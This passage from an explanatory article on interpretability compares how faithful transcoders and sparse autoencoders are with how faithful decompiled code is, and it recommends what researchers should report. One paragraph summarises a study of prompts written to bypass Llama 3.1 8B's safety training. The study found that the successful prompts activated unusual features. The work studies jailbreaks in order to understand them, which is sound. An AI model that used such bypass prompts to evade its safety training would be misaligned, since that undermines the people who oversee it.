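A different simplification had the opposite problem. The researchers made the layer attend only to the bracket with the highest score. The simplified model closely matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than the training data, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone studying it would miss some of the original's mistakes.

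Friedman and colleagues also compressed individual attention heads in networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Compressing what seems to be an induction head, which helps copy names from earlier in a function, had the largest effect. Of the characters in repeated words that the original network predicted correctly, the compressed version predicted 75% the same way on Java, but as few as 61% on programming languages the network had not seen. Java code with deeper nesting than the training data caused no clear drop, so unfamiliar input does not always make a substitute worse.

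Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small network and its sparse autoencoders on children's stories without spelling mistakes, then tested the autoencoders on other stories with added typos. With a typo in every word, the autoencoder for one layer used nearly 30% more distinct features than on clean text. With typos in half the words, a score that combines reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features rose from 527.9 to 568.7. These figures show that the autoencoder's description becomes longer and fits less well, but they do not measure how much the network's predictions would change if the autoencoder's output replaced the original vectors.

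The same team studied prompts written to bypass the safety training of Llama 3.1 8B. Successful prompts activated more features at the final token than unsuccessful ones. Suresh and colleagues argue that the extra features mean these prompts are unusual for the network. If so, a replacement model may be least reliable on the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

Decompilers have a different weakness. How often a program executes an instruction doesn't affect whether a conventional decompiler translates it correctly, so rare inputs are a problem mainly because tests seldom reach the code that handles them. A neural decompiler is trained on programs, so it may do badly on an unusual program, and its errors can affect even ordinary inputs to that program.

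A practical advantage of transcoders is that a researcher studying a particular prompt can run the original network on it and measure the transcoder's error. A large error is a reason to distrust the explanation of that prompt. Untested inputs matter most for general claims, such as the claim that a feature never contributes to a harmful answer, because these cover prompts on which nobody has measured the error.

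### The two tests side by side

| | Decompiled code | Transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the test replaces | One function or a whole program | One MLP layer or all of them |
| What stays original | With function substitution, the rest of the program and its data; with a full rebuild, only outside libraries | The attention weights and any MLPs still in place; in a local replacement model, also the recorded attention patterns and error terms |
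| Reference | The original binary's outputs, or the results that a test suite expects | The original network's predictions or, for loss, the actual next token |
| Unit of verdict | Pass or fail on each input | Usually an average over many tokens |
| How to locate a failure | Rerun the failing input and compare variables at corresponding lines | Find the tokens with the largest change, then restore the original layers one at a time |
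| What the test misses | Inputs outside the test set, and effects that it does not compare, such as memory leaks | Other kinds of text, rare failures within the average, and how attention chooses which positions to read |

Failures are harder to locate in a network than in a program. When two programs should behave identically, the first variable that differs is usually close to the mistake. A transcoder's output differs slightly from the MLP's on almost every token, so the first difference is little help in finding a failure. Researchers can instead measure how much the predictions improve when they put each original layer back, but errors in different layers interact, so these improvements may not sum to the improvement from putting all the layers back at once.

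### What to report about a round trip

A reader first needs to know how much help the substitute had. For decompiled code, this includes any headers from the original source, the number of repair rounds, the model that made the repairs and whether that model was given the tests used for the final score. For a transcoder, researchers should state whether they added error terms or froze the attention patterns. Mao and colleagues do not state this for their agreement rates. They do state that their KL divergence covers only the 100 most likely tokens, so it leaves out rare outputs.

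The report should also say how much of the original system was still running. Mazur and colleagues do this well for their image model. They list which parts the transcoders replaced and which stayed original, and give the image size and number of denoising steps, so another team could repeat the test.

Researchers should explain how they chose the inputs, whether the substitute's training data was similar and what they filtered out. Some filters exclude cases the original got wrong, as in Ameisen and colleagues' 50% figure and Friedman and colleagues' code experiments. This matters because people often study a network to find out why it makes mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits reproduce a network's wrong answers as well as its right ones. The researchers tried several remedies, including replacing each component outside the circuit with a learned constant,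 but large gaps in agreement remained on the IOI task.

A score also needs its baseline. For top-1 agreement, this can be the untouched base model, which Hu, Ward and colleagues include. For loss recovered, it is the ablated loss, along with the method of ablation. The choice of baseline can change which substitute looks better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) altered known circuits to make alternatives of equal size, then checked how often the usual score favoured the circuit that did worse on new prompts. For pairs of altered circuits on the greater-than task, the score did so 4.4% of the time when the missing components were filled in with values from other prompts, and 53.4% of the time, no better than chance, when they were filled in with zeros. But when the known IOI circuits were compared with altered ones, zeros did better than mean values, with the score wrong in 3.9% of cases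 rather than 33.9%.

Finally, researchers should publish the worst cases as well as the mean. For a transcoder, they should report the high percentiles of the KL divergence and list the prompts with the largest values, which takes little extra work because the test has already run those prompts. For decompiled code, they should list each failing input with both outputs, so that anyone with the binary can rerun that input.
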